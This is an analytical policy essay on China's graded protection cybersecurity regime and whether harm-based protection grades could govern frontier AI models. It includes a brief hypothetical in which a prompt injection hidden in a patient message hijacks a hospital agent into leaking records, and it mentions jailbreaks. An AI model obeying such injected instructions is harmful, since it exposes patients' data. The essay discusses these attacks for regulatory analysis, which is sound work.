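# Mandatory protection grades for AI systems: lessons from China's cybersecurity graded protection regime

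## How China's graded protection regime works

Graded protection is China's compulsory scheme for securing computer systems. Its Chinese name is *wangluo anquan dengji baohu*, or *dengbao* for short, and English-speaking lawyers mostly call it the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS). An organisation that runs a network in China, legally called an operator, must assign each of its systems a grade from Level 1 to Level 5 according to the harm that would follow if someone damaged the system or broke into it. The grade determines how much the operator must do. At Level 1, it applies basic controls on its own. From Level 2, it must also register the system with the police (known as filing), and from Level 3 it must also pay an authorised testing body to examine the system every year.

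Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. A capability is anything such a model can do when a competent person sets out to get it done, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software, even if the developer never intended it and no user has yet tried it. Some developers and lawmakers want safeguards to grow stricter as capabilities rise. This resembles graded protection, which China has applied to ordinary information systems for close to two decades, but there are reasons to doubt that such a regime could govern frontier models. A protection grade reflects the harm that follows when something goes wrong with a system, while much of the worry about frontier models concerns models that are working properly. Operators also set the grade while the system is being designed, so it may not account for abilities a model gains after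 release, as users attach new tools to it or train it further.

### The law behind it

China's graded protection scheme is older than its public internet. In February 1994 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued regulations that established the principle of protecting computer information systems by grade. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, was to work out the grades with other departments. In 1999 a national standard, GB 17859, defined five classes of increasingly strict technical protection, ranging from systems where users decide who may open their files to systems where a small tamper-resistant component checks every attempt at access. These classes describe the strength of a system's defences, whereas the five levels in the administrative measures of 2007 describe how much harm would follow if the defences failed. The 2007 measures, issued by the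 police ministry and three other bodies, also set out the routine of filing, testing and inspection that operators still broadly follow.

Graded protection became part of a statute through Article 21 of the Cybersecurity Law, which the standing committee of the national legislature adopted on 7 November 2016 and which took effect on 1 June 2017 (NPC Observer, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*). The law's first amendment, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on artificial intelligence and raised fines (Library of Congress, *China*, 2026). It also renumbered Article 21 as Article 23. Older commentary uses the old number, as does a cross-reference in Article 36 of the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

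Under Article 23, the state implements graded protection, and operators must act in accordance with its requirements. They must have internal security rules and a designated person in charge, defend against viruses and intrusions, monitor their networks and keep the logs for at least six months, take measures such as backup of important data and encryption, and fulfil any other duties under laws and administrative regulations. The five levels, the police filing and the grade test come from the 2007 measures, ministry notices and national standards. Article 23 does not mention them, and applies them to operators only by requiring compliance with the regime's requirements.

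Those standards, which practitioners call "2.0", took effect in December 2019, after the law, and extended the controls to cloud platforms, mobile systems, the Internet of Things and industrial control systems.

A State Council regulation on graded protection should sit between the statute and the standards. The Ministry of Public Security published a draft in June 2018, but eight years later the State Council appears not to have adopted it. The State Council's legislative plan of 11 May 2026, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), does not include the regulation among the 24 it lists to make or revise, only in a looser list of drafts under preparation. 法治网's *以良法夯实网络安全法治根基* (2026), a September commentary on the website of the newspaper Legal Daily, lists the regulations on critical infrastructure and on network data as having come into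 force to support the Cybersecurity Law, but does not list one on graded protection. That omission is weak evidence because the list was open-ended, but it is consistent with the plan. The regime the police run therefore has a firm basis in statute and a detailed technical rulebook, but its procedures still depend on ministry documents.

### One system through the five steps

A hypothetical hospital in a provincial city is building an online service for booking appointments and reading test results. The service belongs at Level 3.

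The hospital first grades its own system. The Guiding Opinions that the Ministry of Public Security issued in July 2020 (translated in DigiChina's *Translation*, 2020) place grading in the planning and design stage and require the operator to consider what the network does, whom it serves, how widely, and what data it handles. The grade depends on who would be harmed and how badly. The hospital explains its reasoning in a grading report, and for anything above Level 1 it also needs an expert review and its sector regulator's approval. The Cybersecurity Law contains no separate penalty for choosing the wrong grade, and any correction comes at the next step.

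In the filing step, the hospital submits its papers to the police and also files with the health authorities. The police check the documents and the grade, and issue a filing certificate if both are in order. If they think the grade is wrong, under the 2007 measures they send the operator back to reconsider it. A certificate shows that the police accepted the classification, not that the system is secure, because nobody has yet had to test it. Operators may also have to update a filing after it is accepted. In 2025 the ministry called for a fresh round of filing. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners writing in *Cybersecurity 2026*, operators had to update the filing for every system at Level 2 or above between 8 March and 30 November, and had to complete a new questionnaire on their data and its flows across the border.

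Now the hospital has to build the controls, or repair them if the service already exists. A national standard, the Basic Requirements, lists what each level needs. The Guiding Opinions describe the architecture as "one centre and three protections", meaning a central point for managing security plus defences for the communications network, the boundaries between zones, and the computers themselves. A Level 3 operator's further duties include using encryption properly, which is assessed separately, and controlling the outside firms that design, build or maintain the system. The hospital may move the service to a cloud provider or buy in security staff. Since 2025, operators at Level 3 and above must also send the police and their sector regulator a yearly protection work plan covering the state of their assets, the repairs they intend and a schedule for later work. Yin and colleagues give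 30 June 2025 as the first deadline.

Operators at any filed level should look for weaknesses, but from Level 3 they must also hire a testing body that meets national rules to carry out a grade test once a year, and send the report to the police and the sector regulator. The hospital signs a confidentiality agreement with the testers and supervises their work. Since 2025, a system with a single major risk cannot be rated "compliant", whatever its score. English versions of the Guiding Opinions differ on whether a new Level 3 network must pass the test before it enters operation. The version already cited requires "passing" it, while DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020) requires only "undergoing" it. Under the first wording, a hospital with a bad result may not open its service, whereas under the second the test is still compulsory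 but the consequences of a bad result seem to be discretionary.

Police carry out the last step, inspection. The Ministry of Public Security replaced its 2018 inspection rules in August 2026, with effect from 1 October. The summary on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, 新华网's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026), describes online patrols followed by on-site checks, routine inspections and special campaigns. Before inspecting a site, police should inform the cyberspace authorities and the sector regulator and try to inspect jointly with them, to avoid duplicate visits to the same company. Only police at city level or above may organise remote vulnerability probes or penetration tests, in which inspectors try to break in. The consultation draft, 公安部's *公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法（征求意见稿）*, also required police to tell the operator the time and scope of such a test beforehand.

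These inspections go well beyond graded protection and also cover legal duties on data and personal information. They apply to providers of network products and services as well as to operators, according to *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), a note from the American technology trade body USITO. *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that algorithms now fall more explicitly within the inspections' scope. An inspection may end with an order to fix problems, a formal police notice letter, or a penalty.

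Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law sets penalties that increase with the severity of the consequences. The scale below is from the CSET translation.

| Situation | Operator failing its general duties, including Article 23 | Critical infrastructure operator failing its additional duties | Individuals responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure comes to light | Order to repair, warning, optional fine of RMB 10,000–50,000 | Order to repair, warning, optional fine of RMB 50,000–100,000 | None |
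| The operator refuses to repair, or harm follows | RMB 50,000–500,000 | RMB 100,000–1 million | RMB 10,000–100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | RMB 500,000–2 million | RMB 500,000–2 million | RMB 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as loss of critical infrastructure's main functions | RMB 2 million–10 million | RMB 2 million–10 million | RMB 200,000–1 million |

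At the exchange rate CSET uses, about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, a hospital that had simply neglected its duties would face a first fine of at most about $7,400. The maximum fine on the scale is about $1.5 million. Before the amendment, the maximum for a critical infrastructure operator was RMB 1 million, as the lawyer 方 (2026) points out in *迈入“智能时代”新阶段 看网络安全法的变与不变*, so the ceiling has risen tenfold. Still, the fine is small for a large firm that has not yet suffered a breach.

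Commercial pressure may do more than fines to make operators comply. Yin and colleagues call the certification effectively a licence for market access, because an operator without it can lose public contracts and sector licences in fields such as finance and energy. They give no figures for how often this happens, but they advise companies on such matters, and their claim is consistent with the regime's low initial fines.

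### Who holds authority

Several agencies share responsibility for the regime. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law makes the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency for internet policy and content, responsible for overall coordination. It leaves supervision to the telecommunications ministry, the police and others "within the scope of their respective duties". Article 61 lets "relevant main oversight departments" impose the fines but doesn't name those departments.

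The history of the two agencies helps explain the vagueness. The police ministry had been running graded protection for about a decade when the Cybersecurity Law took effect, while the Cyberspace Administration dated only from 2014. In their introduction to the 2020 Guiding Opinions, Graham Webster and Paul Triolo of DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, describe a long bureaucratic struggle over who would set security standards and review products. They read the Opinions as a sign that the police ministry had gained a good deal of influence, since the text hardly mentions the Cyberspace Administration. They add that the Cyberspace Administration kept its reviews of supply-chain security in procurement.

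The police are the leading authority in graded protection. The ministry writes the notices, and the local police accept filings, receive test reports and inspect. In the experience of Yin and colleagues, the Cyberspace Administration usually takes a softer approach, with informal inquiries, private talks, orders to fix problems and only occasional penalties. Sector regulators, such as those for finance or health, know what the systems in their field are for and may write grading guidance for their industry. Sector floors (minimum grades for types of system) come from this guidance. The regulators also get copies of the filings and test reports.

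Testing bodies have no public power. They examine and report on the operators that hire them. The police supervise the testing bodies in their area and check the background of the staff. A tester that breaks the national rules on testing faces a warning and perhaps a fine of up to RMB 100,000. If the case is serious or the tester refuses to correct its conduct, the fine can reach RMB 1 million and the authorities can close the business. The operator remains responsible for security even when it outsources the work, under the principle in the Guiding Opinions that "whoever manages is responsible, whoever operates is responsible".

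### Critical information infrastructure

A second regime, for critical information infrastructure, runs alongside graded protection. Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law covers networks in fields such as telecommunications, energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, and any others whose failure or data leaks could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. This protection applies "on the basis of" graded protection, so operators must meet the requirements of both regimes. The operator of a power grid's control system, for example, must grade it, file it and have it tested like any other operator, and also meet the extra duties. Under the 2020 grading standard, such a system should in principle be at Level 3 or higher.

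The extra duties require the operator to set up a dedicated security body and run background checks on people in key posts. Purchases that may affect national security must go through a state review. Personal information and important data from operations in China must stay in the country unless the operator completes a security assessment before sending them abroad. The operator must also have its networks tested for risks once a year. It may do this testing itself, but not the yearly grade test required at Level 3.

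The two regimes differ more in how they select systems than in the duties they impose. Under graded protection, the operator proposes its own grade and the police check it. For critical infrastructure, the authority responsible for the sector writes the criteria, decides which systems meet them, and informs the operator and the Ministry of Public Security. An operator therefore cannot keep its system off the list by understating its importance, though an operator not on the list can ask to take part voluntarily. The State Council's 2021 regulation on critical information infrastructure kept the sector authorities in this role, with the Ministry of Public Security guiding and supervising them and the Cyberspace Administration coordinating overall.

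The 2020 Guiding Opinions also require operators to report major changes to a facility or system that may affect its status on the list. The sector authority must then decide again whether it belongs there.

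## What a protection grade measures and what it is attached to

Operators grade each bounded system separately, based on how much harm damage to it would cause, so a single hospital can run a Level 3 system for patient records and a Level 1 system for ordering stationery.

Standardization Administration of PRC's *Information security technology* (2020), the national standard GB/T 22240-2020, sets the rules for choosing a grade. It replaced a 2008 edition in November 2020 and applies to every system except those that handle state secrets. Under the standard, a system counts as damaged if it stops working or if somebody alters, leaks, loses or destroys its data.

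### The grading matrix

To find the grade, the operator works out whose interests the damage would harm and how badly. The standard sorts those interests into three classes: the legal rights of individuals and organisations, public order and the public interest, and national security. Public order includes the normal work of government offices, schools and hospitals, and the public interest includes people's access to public services. The operator considers national security first, then public order and the public interest, then individuals and organisations. The matrix below gives the level for each combination of interest and severity of harm.

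| Who is harmed | General damage | Serious damage | Particularly serious damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and organisations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Public order and public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

The National Radio and Television Administration's *Classification guide for classified protection of broadcasting cybersecurity* (2020), which adapts the national standard for broadcasters, gives the same values for all nine cells. Older documents differ in one cell. *GA/T 1389-2017* (2017), a guide from the police ministry, and the ministry's 2018 draft regulation both put particularly serious damage to individuals and organisations at Level 3. The final national standard, in Code of China's translation, *Information security technology* (2020), puts it at Level 2. Its foreword lists the main changes since 2008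 and mentions none to the matrix, so the ministry's stricter rule seems never to have entered the national standard.

That cell matters because the compulsory yearly grade test starts at Level 3. A system comes under yearly testing only if a breach would harm the public or the state. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost its design files therefore never has to commission a test, provided the damage would stop at the company and its customers.

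The broadcasting guide defines three degrees of damage. Damage is general when an organisation works less well but can still carry out its main functions, with small financial losses and limited effects on society. It is serious when the main functions suffer badly, and particularly serious when the organisation can no longer perform them or the losses are extremely high. The definitions give no numbers, such as people affected or yuan lost, so the degree is a matter of judgement, and two careful operators could assign different degrees to the same system.

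Guidance from sector regulators can narrow disagreement over grades. The broadcasting regulator recommends Level 4 for a national broadcaster's system for putting programmes on air, because a fault there could do particularly serious damage to public order and serious damage to national security. It recommends Level 3 for the equivalent system at a provincial station and Level 2 for the systems for making programmes. Level 5 is very rare. China's first filing certificate for a Level 5 system was issued only in January 2026, at a conference in Chengdu, according to a Global Times report, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026).

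### Grading information and service separately

The operator goes through the matrix twice, once for the information in the system and once for the service it provides. Information security concerns what happens if data leak, change or disappear, and service security concerns what happens if the system stops or works badly. A public flood-warning service holds no confidential data, but people depend on it when a flood is coming. An archive of old psychiatric files could be offline for a week with little effect, but a leak from it could seriously harm the patients.

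The Standardization Administration of PRC suggests judging a loss of service by the area covered, the number of users or the volume of business, and a loss of information by the direct financial loss and the cost of recovering the data. Each loss gets its own level, and the higher one becomes the grade of the whole system, so a system at Level 2 on both counts stays at Level 2.

### Worked example: a city hospital

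An earlier example was a hospital in a provincial city that lets patients book appointments and read test results online. Suppose that it is a tertiary hospital, the top tier in China's ranking of hospitals, and that its IT department runs the booking service and the patient records behind it as one system. The records cover half a million residents.

The Guangdong computer network security association's *Guidelines for classified Protection of Information System of Medical Institutions* (2023), which some three dozen hospitals helped to draft, treats damage to hospital systems as harming the public and individuals but not national security. The hospital then has four judgements to make.

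| What goes wrong | Who is harmed | How badly | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records leak or an intruder alters them | Individual patients | Particularly serious | 2 |
| Records leak or an intruder alters them | Public interest | Serious | 3 |
| The system is down for a day or more | Individual patients | Serious | 2 |
| The system is down for a day or more | Public order | Serious | 3 |

Exposing a patient's HIV status or psychiatric history can do extremely severe damage to that person, but the matrix assigns harm to individuals no higher than Level 2. The hospital reaches Level 3 because of scale. A leak affecting half a million people would discourage residents from using a public hospital, and the guidelines count people's use of medical institutions as part of the public interest.

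If the service went down, doctors could not see patients' allergies, past scans or medication lists, and clinics across the city would cancel appointments. That is serious damage to public order. Level 4 would require particularly serious damage, and staff could still treat emergencies using paper, so Level 3 is the better judgement for the service. The information is also graded Level 3, so the system as a whole is Level 3.

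The Guangdong guidelines give the same answer more directly. For service security, they score clinical systems such as electronic records 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether the hospital is primary, secondary or tertiary. Appointment management scores only 2 even at a tertiary hospital, presumably because patients can still queue at the desk. If the hospital had graded the booking service alone, and judged that a leak of appointment times would do only general damage to the public, the service would have been Level 2 and avoided the yearly test. The same software can thus get a different grade depending on where the operator sets the system's boundary, which is one way operators understate grades.

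The scoring table also wrongly gives all harm to individuals a score of 1, however severe, while the national matrix, printed a few pages earlier in the guidelines, assigns Level 2 to serious harm. A small primary hospital that expected a leak to seriously harm only its own patients would be Level 1 under the table and Level 2 under the matrix. At Level 1, it would need neither an expert review nor a police filing.

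### Test results, risk estimates and capability thresholds

The hospital reached its grade without considering the quality of its defences. Those are assessed in a grade test, under a separate national standard, *Evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity* (2019). If the hospital spent heavily on security, its test result would improve, but the system would still be at Level 3 because a successful breach would hurt the same people. A neighbouring hospital with the same kind of system and no working backups would have the same grade and a very poor test result.

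Protection grades are easy to confuse with ratings of how well a system is defended, because some of those ratings use the same labels. In June 2026 the state news site Xinhua and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology published a guide to grading assistant agents, meaning AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. 新华网's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes its scale, which also runs from L1 to L5. An L1 agent has basic protection, and an L5 agent can withstand sophisticated, persistent attackers. Under graded protection, Level 5 instead means that losing the system would do the gravest harm, even if the system is badly defended.

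A risk estimate combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, often by multiplying the two:

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity}$$

A protection grade reflects how severe a breach would be, but not how likely it is. If a breach would cost either of two hospitals RMB 50 million, they get the same grade even if one faces a 1% chance of a breach each year and the other a 20% chance. Their expected yearly losses would be RMB 500,000 and RMB 10 million. China has a separate standard for estimating risk, *Information security technology* (2022).

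Leaving out likelihood helps a regulator keep grades stable, because the chance of a breach changes whenever someone finds a new flaw or installs a patch, while the number of patients in a database changes slowly. It also stops an operator from arguing its grade down by claiming that nobody would bother to attack it. But a grade is a poor guide to what to fix first, since an operator with ten Level 3 systems still needs a risk estimate to know which one is in the most danger.

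A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Some AI developers set such thresholds for their own models. Ability is not a factor in the grading matrix. A province's railway ticketing system could belong at Level 3 because its failure would strand millions of people, although it can only sell tickets. An experimental model used by a dozen researchers might be able to write novel malware, but hardly anyone outside the laboratory would suffer if it went offline for a month.

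### Harm to a system and harm done by one

That last contrast comes from a difference in where the harm starts. In the Standardization Administration of the PRC's grading standard, harm to people, the public or the state is "achieved by destroying the object of classified protection". The operator imagines the system broken and works out who would be harmed.

Much of the concern about frontier models is about harm from a model that is working normally. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes from the national committee that is also responsible for the grading standard, and it has its own appendix on grading AI risks. Its preface warns of AI that makes cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and of models that improve themselves in ways people may be unable to predict or control. A March 2026 report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and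 Strategy, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, is about terrorists and transnational criminal groups misusing frontier models. If a terrorist gets useful instructions from a chatbot, the chatbot is undamaged, the service stays online and no data is leaked, so the harm falls outside what the protection grade measures.

The boundary between the two kinds of harm is not always clear. If an intruder takes over a dam's control system and opens the gates, the grade covers the resulting flood because the intruder tampered with the system. Similarly, someone who steals a model from its developer has breached the developer's system, and whatever the thief does with the model is a consequence of that breach. A grade could therefore take account of misuse that follows theft or hijacking.

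One could go further and treat a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, as a kind of tampering. The grade would then have to reflect everything the model could do without those safeguards, which would indirectly bring capability into the matrix. The 2020 standard does not settle the point. Its list of typical systems includes cloud platforms, industrial control systems and the Internet of Things, but not AI models.

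Even that reading would not cover a customer who does harm while staying within the safeguards, or a model that goes wrong on its own. 马 reports that Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, raised the second problem at the Chengdu conference. Wu argued that most current AI problems are internal failures with no attacker, so attack-and-defense exercises are of little use for most AI applications. The standard covers accidents as well as attacks, so a crash caused by a software fault counts as damage, but it is much harder to say the same of a confident wrong answer from a model running normally.

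### Where the graded object ends

Before assigning a grade, the operator has to identify the object being graded. Under the standard, this can be an information system, network infrastructure such as a telecoms network, or a data resource, which Code of China's translation defines as a "collection of data that has or is expected to have value". The 2020 edition added rules for grading infrastructure and data.

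Under the broadcasting guide, an information system can be graded as a separate object only if it has an identifiable body with the main responsibility for its security, carries a relatively independent business application, and contains several connected resources. The Guangdong hospital guidelines therefore advise operators to avoid grading a single server, terminal or network device on its own. A hospital's laboratory system can share network equipment with the records system and still count as a separate object, because its main workflow is independent.

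The standard has more specific rules for particular technologies. In the Internet of Things, the sensors, network and application form one object. In a factory, the field devices and process controls form one object, and production management is a separate one. An operator may grade a mobile app, its phones and its wireless network as one object, or grade them together with the business system the app serves. If one body is responsible for both a large dataset and the platform that processes it, it should grade them together; otherwise, the responsible bodies grade them separately.

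Cloud computing has its own grading rule because the customer's system runs on the provider's machines. In a public cloud, the provider grades its platform and each customer grades the business system it runs there. A provider that sells different types of service, such as bare computing power and ready-made software, must also divide its platform into separate objects for grading. A hospital that moves its records to a public cloud must still grade its own system and cannot substitute the provider's grade.

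In principle, the platform's grade must be no lower than that of any business system it carries or will carry. The provider hosting the hospital therefore needs a platform at Level 3 or above. A private cloud takes the highest grade among its systems. If a private cloud carries only one system and the same body maintains both, the operator may grade them as one object.

### Drawing the boundary around AI

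An AI developer could draw the boundary in several ways under these rules, and each leaves something out. The most basic is to draw it around the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and stored as files. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents for definitions. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under that definition, a model alone fits the standard's idea of an information system poorly, because it carries no business application until someone builds a service around it. Weights do look like a data resource, because they are a clearly valuable collection of data.

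If a developer graded its model's weights as data, the grade for secret weights would depend on what a thief could do with them, so a dangerous model might get a high grade. Once the developer published the weights, there would be no secret to steal, and losing the original file would matter little because thousands of copies would exist elsewhere. The main remaining danger would be someone tampering with the copy that others download. The grade would probably fall just as the developer lost control over who used the model. Grading only the weights would also leave out the online service, its users' conversations, the filters around the model, and every copy that other people run.

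It is much easier to draw a boundary around a public chatbot. One company is responsible for it, it provides one service, and its servers, accounts, conversation logs and model work together. It would often reach Level 3, because the broadcasting guide, in line with the national rules, puts big-data platforms that hold large amounts of personal information and serve the public at Level 3 or above in principle. But the grade would mostly reflect how widely the chatbot is used. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users could get a higher grade than a far more capable model that a company offers to 200 customers, unless that company also counted the harm that theft of the model would cause.

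The grade would not cover what people might do with the chatbot's answers. China addresses the safety of generative AI services partly through a separate national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Drawing the boundary around the service can also leave problems inside the model unaddressed. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the remedy applied to the service, while the data may have remained embedded in the model.

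Many AI products are applications that reach another company's model over the internet. The cloud rule suggests that the model company would grade its platform and the application developer would grade its own product. Chinese authorities already divide responsibility in much this way elsewhere. On 6 December 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau stated that a registered base model does not exempt the companies that use it, and that an application serving the public must complete its own registration and security assessment. The statement, in 每经网's *生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), concerns the registration of generative AI, which is a separate procedure from filing a protection grade. A Chinese court reasoned similarly when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. As Sun and colleagues describe the case, the court found the developers at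 fault, not the underlying model, because components they had added had elicited the content.

Two separate grades would still not account for the dependence between the products. If 1,000 small applications, each at Level 2, ran on the same model, the cloud rule would require only Level 2 for the platform, because the platform's grade must be at least as high as that of its highest-graded customer. But if the model failed, all 1,000 applications would stop at once, and the combined damage to the public could be far worse than Level 2 implies. The standard lets the provider choose a higher grade for that reason, but the cloud rule doesn't require the provider to add up the harm. The provider may not know its customers' grades. A hospital could connect its Level 3 records system to a model whose provider expected only small shops as customers.

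An agent with access to other systems is the hardest to grade, because much of the damage it could do lies outside its own software. Suppose the hospital installs an agent that reads patients' messages, checks their records and books appointments. If the hospital treats the agent as a small separate system, the agent might be graded Level 2, since staff could do the same work by hand if it broke. But an attacker could hide instructions in a patient's message (a prompt injection) that make the agent send out other patients' records, which could do as much harm as a breach of the Level 3 system.

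The hospital could instead grade the agent as part of the records system, as an operator may grade a mobile app together with the business system it serves. That works as long as the agent uses only that system. If it also uses a pharmacy's ordering system and an insurer's claims system, three operators are each responsible for part of what it does, and none of their grades covers a chain of actions across all three systems.

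A third option would extend the cloud rule and give the agent at least the grade of the most important system it can operate. This comes closest to measuring the harm a hijacked agent could do. But the grade would then depend on permissions that a user can change in a minute by connecting a new account, and it would cover only systems the agent has permission to use. An agent with open internet access can also attack strangers' systems, and none of these boundaries would include that harm unless the operator treated the agent's own misconduct as damage to the agent.

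## Under-grading and over-grading

Suppose the hospital grades its booking agent at Level 2. That could be a reasonable judgement, an honest mistake or a deliberate attempt to avoid the yearly test, and the police would see the same grade on the form in all three cases.

Under-grading means assigning a system a lower protection grade than the rules imply, and over-grading means assigning a higher one. Because terms such as "serious damage" leave room for more than one answer, it is better to compare the operator's grade with a range. The range contains every grade that a competent person could defend if they knew all the facts and applied the standard correctly. If the lowest such grade is $L_{\min}$ and the highest is $L_{\max}$, an operator that assigns grade $g$ has

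$$\text{under-graded if } g < L_{\min}, \qquad \text{over-graded if } g > L_{\max}$$

Any grade inside the range counts as honest disagreement, even if the operator picked the lowest because it was cheapest. The definition does not depend on motive, so a careful, well-meaning operator can still under-grade.

Some mistakes put a grade outside the defensible range under any reading of "serious". An operator might report 50,000 patient records when it holds 500,000, forget to consider the public interest, or misread the matrix. The small primary hospital that followed the Guangdong scoring table, as its local association recommended, under-graded its system at Level 1, because the national matrix gives Level 2. Grading a hospital's booking service apart from its records is harder to judge. Level 2 may be defensible if the service really runs as an independent business application, but it is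 probably too low if the service displays test results from the records system, because the two are then barely separate in practice.

A cloud provider that chooses Level 3 when all its customers are at Level 2 has not over-graded, because the cloud rule sets only a minimum. An operator that follows a sector floor to Level 3 when the matrix alone would give Level 2 has not over-graded either, because the regulator's guidance is part of the rules.

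### Who checks the operator's grade

A guide from 南昌大学 (Nanchang University) lists the three outside checks in order, with experts first, then the sector authority, then the police. The experts can catch a misread matrix or an implausibly mild account of the harm. The sector authority can compare the system with others of its type, and the police can send a grade back.

All three checks start from the operator's own description of the system. If a company splits one service into two modest ones and describes them separately, reviewers would have to know the business well to notice that neither is useful alone.

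An operator that wrongly puts a system at Level 1 avoids all three checks, so filing is least likely to reveal the most extreme under-grading. A system left off the operator's inventory also avoids the checks. A firm that files a Level 3 system at Level 2 faces the initial review but gets less attention afterwards. Police inspection rules from the regime's earlier years call for a visit every year to operators of Level 3 systems and every six months to operators of Level 4 systems, but set no interval for Level 2.

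### The operator's calculation

The main financial reason to under-grade is to avoid the cost of stronger controls and the yearly test. Against that, the operator risks a penalty, a breach that better controls would have stopped, and the loss of customers who insist on a higher grade. For a single year, under-grading pays if

$$S > pF + qH + B$$

where $S$ is the yearly saving, $p$ is the chance that the authorities discover the wrong grade, $F$ is the cost to the operator if they do, $q$ is the added chance of a serious breach, $H$ is the operator's own loss from such a breach, and $B$ is the profit it loses by not holding the higher grade.

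Suppose a private chain of clinics has a records system that belongs at Level 3. All the figures here are illustrative. Staff, controls and testing cost RMB 300,000 a year at Level 3 and RMB 100,000 at Level 2, so grading the system at Level 2 saves RMB 200,000 a year. The chance of discovery is 5%, and discovery would cost RMB 150,000. Of this, RMB 50,000 is the maximum fine for a first failure without harmful consequences, and RMB 100,000 is for hurried repairs. Weaker controls add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a breach that would cost the chain RMB 2 million. No customer asks for a Level 3 certificate.

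$$0.05 \times 150{,}000 + 0.01 \times 2{,}000{,}000 + 0 = 27{,}500$$

Under-grading leaves the chain RMB 172,500 ahead. If nothing else changed, a fine would have to reach about RMB 3.5 million, 70 times the amount assumed, to remove the advantage. The calculation also omits patients' losses. If a breach would cost patients RMB 40 million in total, the weaker controls impose an expected loss of RMB 400,000 a year, twice what the chain saves, on people who had no say in the grade.

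Actual penalties have been mild. In penalty guidelines written before the Cybersecurity Law's 2026 amendment, the Beijing police put an operator's failure to meet its general security duties, which include graded protection, in the least serious of three classes. The accompanying penalty table prescribed only a correction order and a warning if no harm followed. The amended law allows but does not require a fine in such cases.

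A contract can matter much more than a fine. If a public insurer will deal only with Level 3 platforms, and its business would earn the clinics RMB 250,000 a year in profit, then $B$ is 250,000 and the correct grade becomes the cheaper choice. The same contract could lead a competitor whose system belongs at Level 2 to over-grade. It would spend an extra RMB 200,000 to earn RMB 250,000, and the law does not fine over-grading. This is the likely effect of the market access licence that Yin and colleagues describe.

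Officials weigh the choice differently because they spend public money and may lose their jobs after a breach. If a city bureau's head of IT chose Level 3, he or she can tell investigators that the bureau took the stricter course, whereas one who chose a defensible Level 2 has to explain why the harm looked smaller beforehand. Over-grading does the official little harm, but the bureau pays for it every year and may have less to spend on the systems where a breach would do serious damage.

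### Splitting and bundling

An operator can change a system's grade without misstating any facts by changing the boundary of the graded object. Splitting a system can lower the grade of its parts, as with the hospital's booking service. Bundling can lead to over-grading or under-grading. An operator may put a minor system inside a Level 3 object because one test is cheaper than two, which gives the minor system more protection than it needs. Or it may describe a collection of unrelated applications as a single "office platform" at Level 2, so that an important one goes unnoticed.

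Operators can have good technical reasons to split or combine systems, so the number of filings alone isn't enough evidence that an operator is avoiding the rules. A useful test is whether the parts could fail separately. If an attacker who breaks into one half can immediately read the other half's database, the split has not limited the harm.

Chinese regulators have dealt with this more directly in related schemes. *网络安全 2026*, an annual report from the security company NSFOCUS (绿盟科技), describes the measures on certifying exports of personal information, in force since January 2026. They forbid companies to split data into smaller quantities to get around the procedure.

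The national security label for consumer cameras includes a physical check against false bundling. A manufacturer may group several models and have a laboratory test one in full, but it must declare that the chips, firmware and other listed features match. Under the label rules that the Cyberspace Administration and two ministries issued in June 2026, the laboratory then picks 10% of the models at random, rounded up (three in a group of 25), and checks them for consistency. If they differ in ways that matter, the manufacturer has to regroup its products and test again. The Cyberspace Administration's draft rules for smart locks, published in November 2026, would apply the same check to locks and require the security chip and the fingerprint or face sensors to match as well.

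In a similar check on graded protection, the police could pick a few of an operator's systems at random and ask independent experts to redraw the system boundaries by examining the network. This would cost more than reading a grading report, but it would cover Level 1 systems and systems missing from the inventory, which the present review does not.

### Sector floors

Regulators can also limit misgrading by setting grades for some systems in advance. In health care, ministry guidance from 2011 put the core systems of the top class of tertiary hospitals at Level 3 or above in principle, and rules from 2018 required Level 3 protection for online hospitals. A hospital subject to such a minimum can no longer justify a lower grade by arguing that a leak would do only general damage, though it can still dispute which systems are "core".

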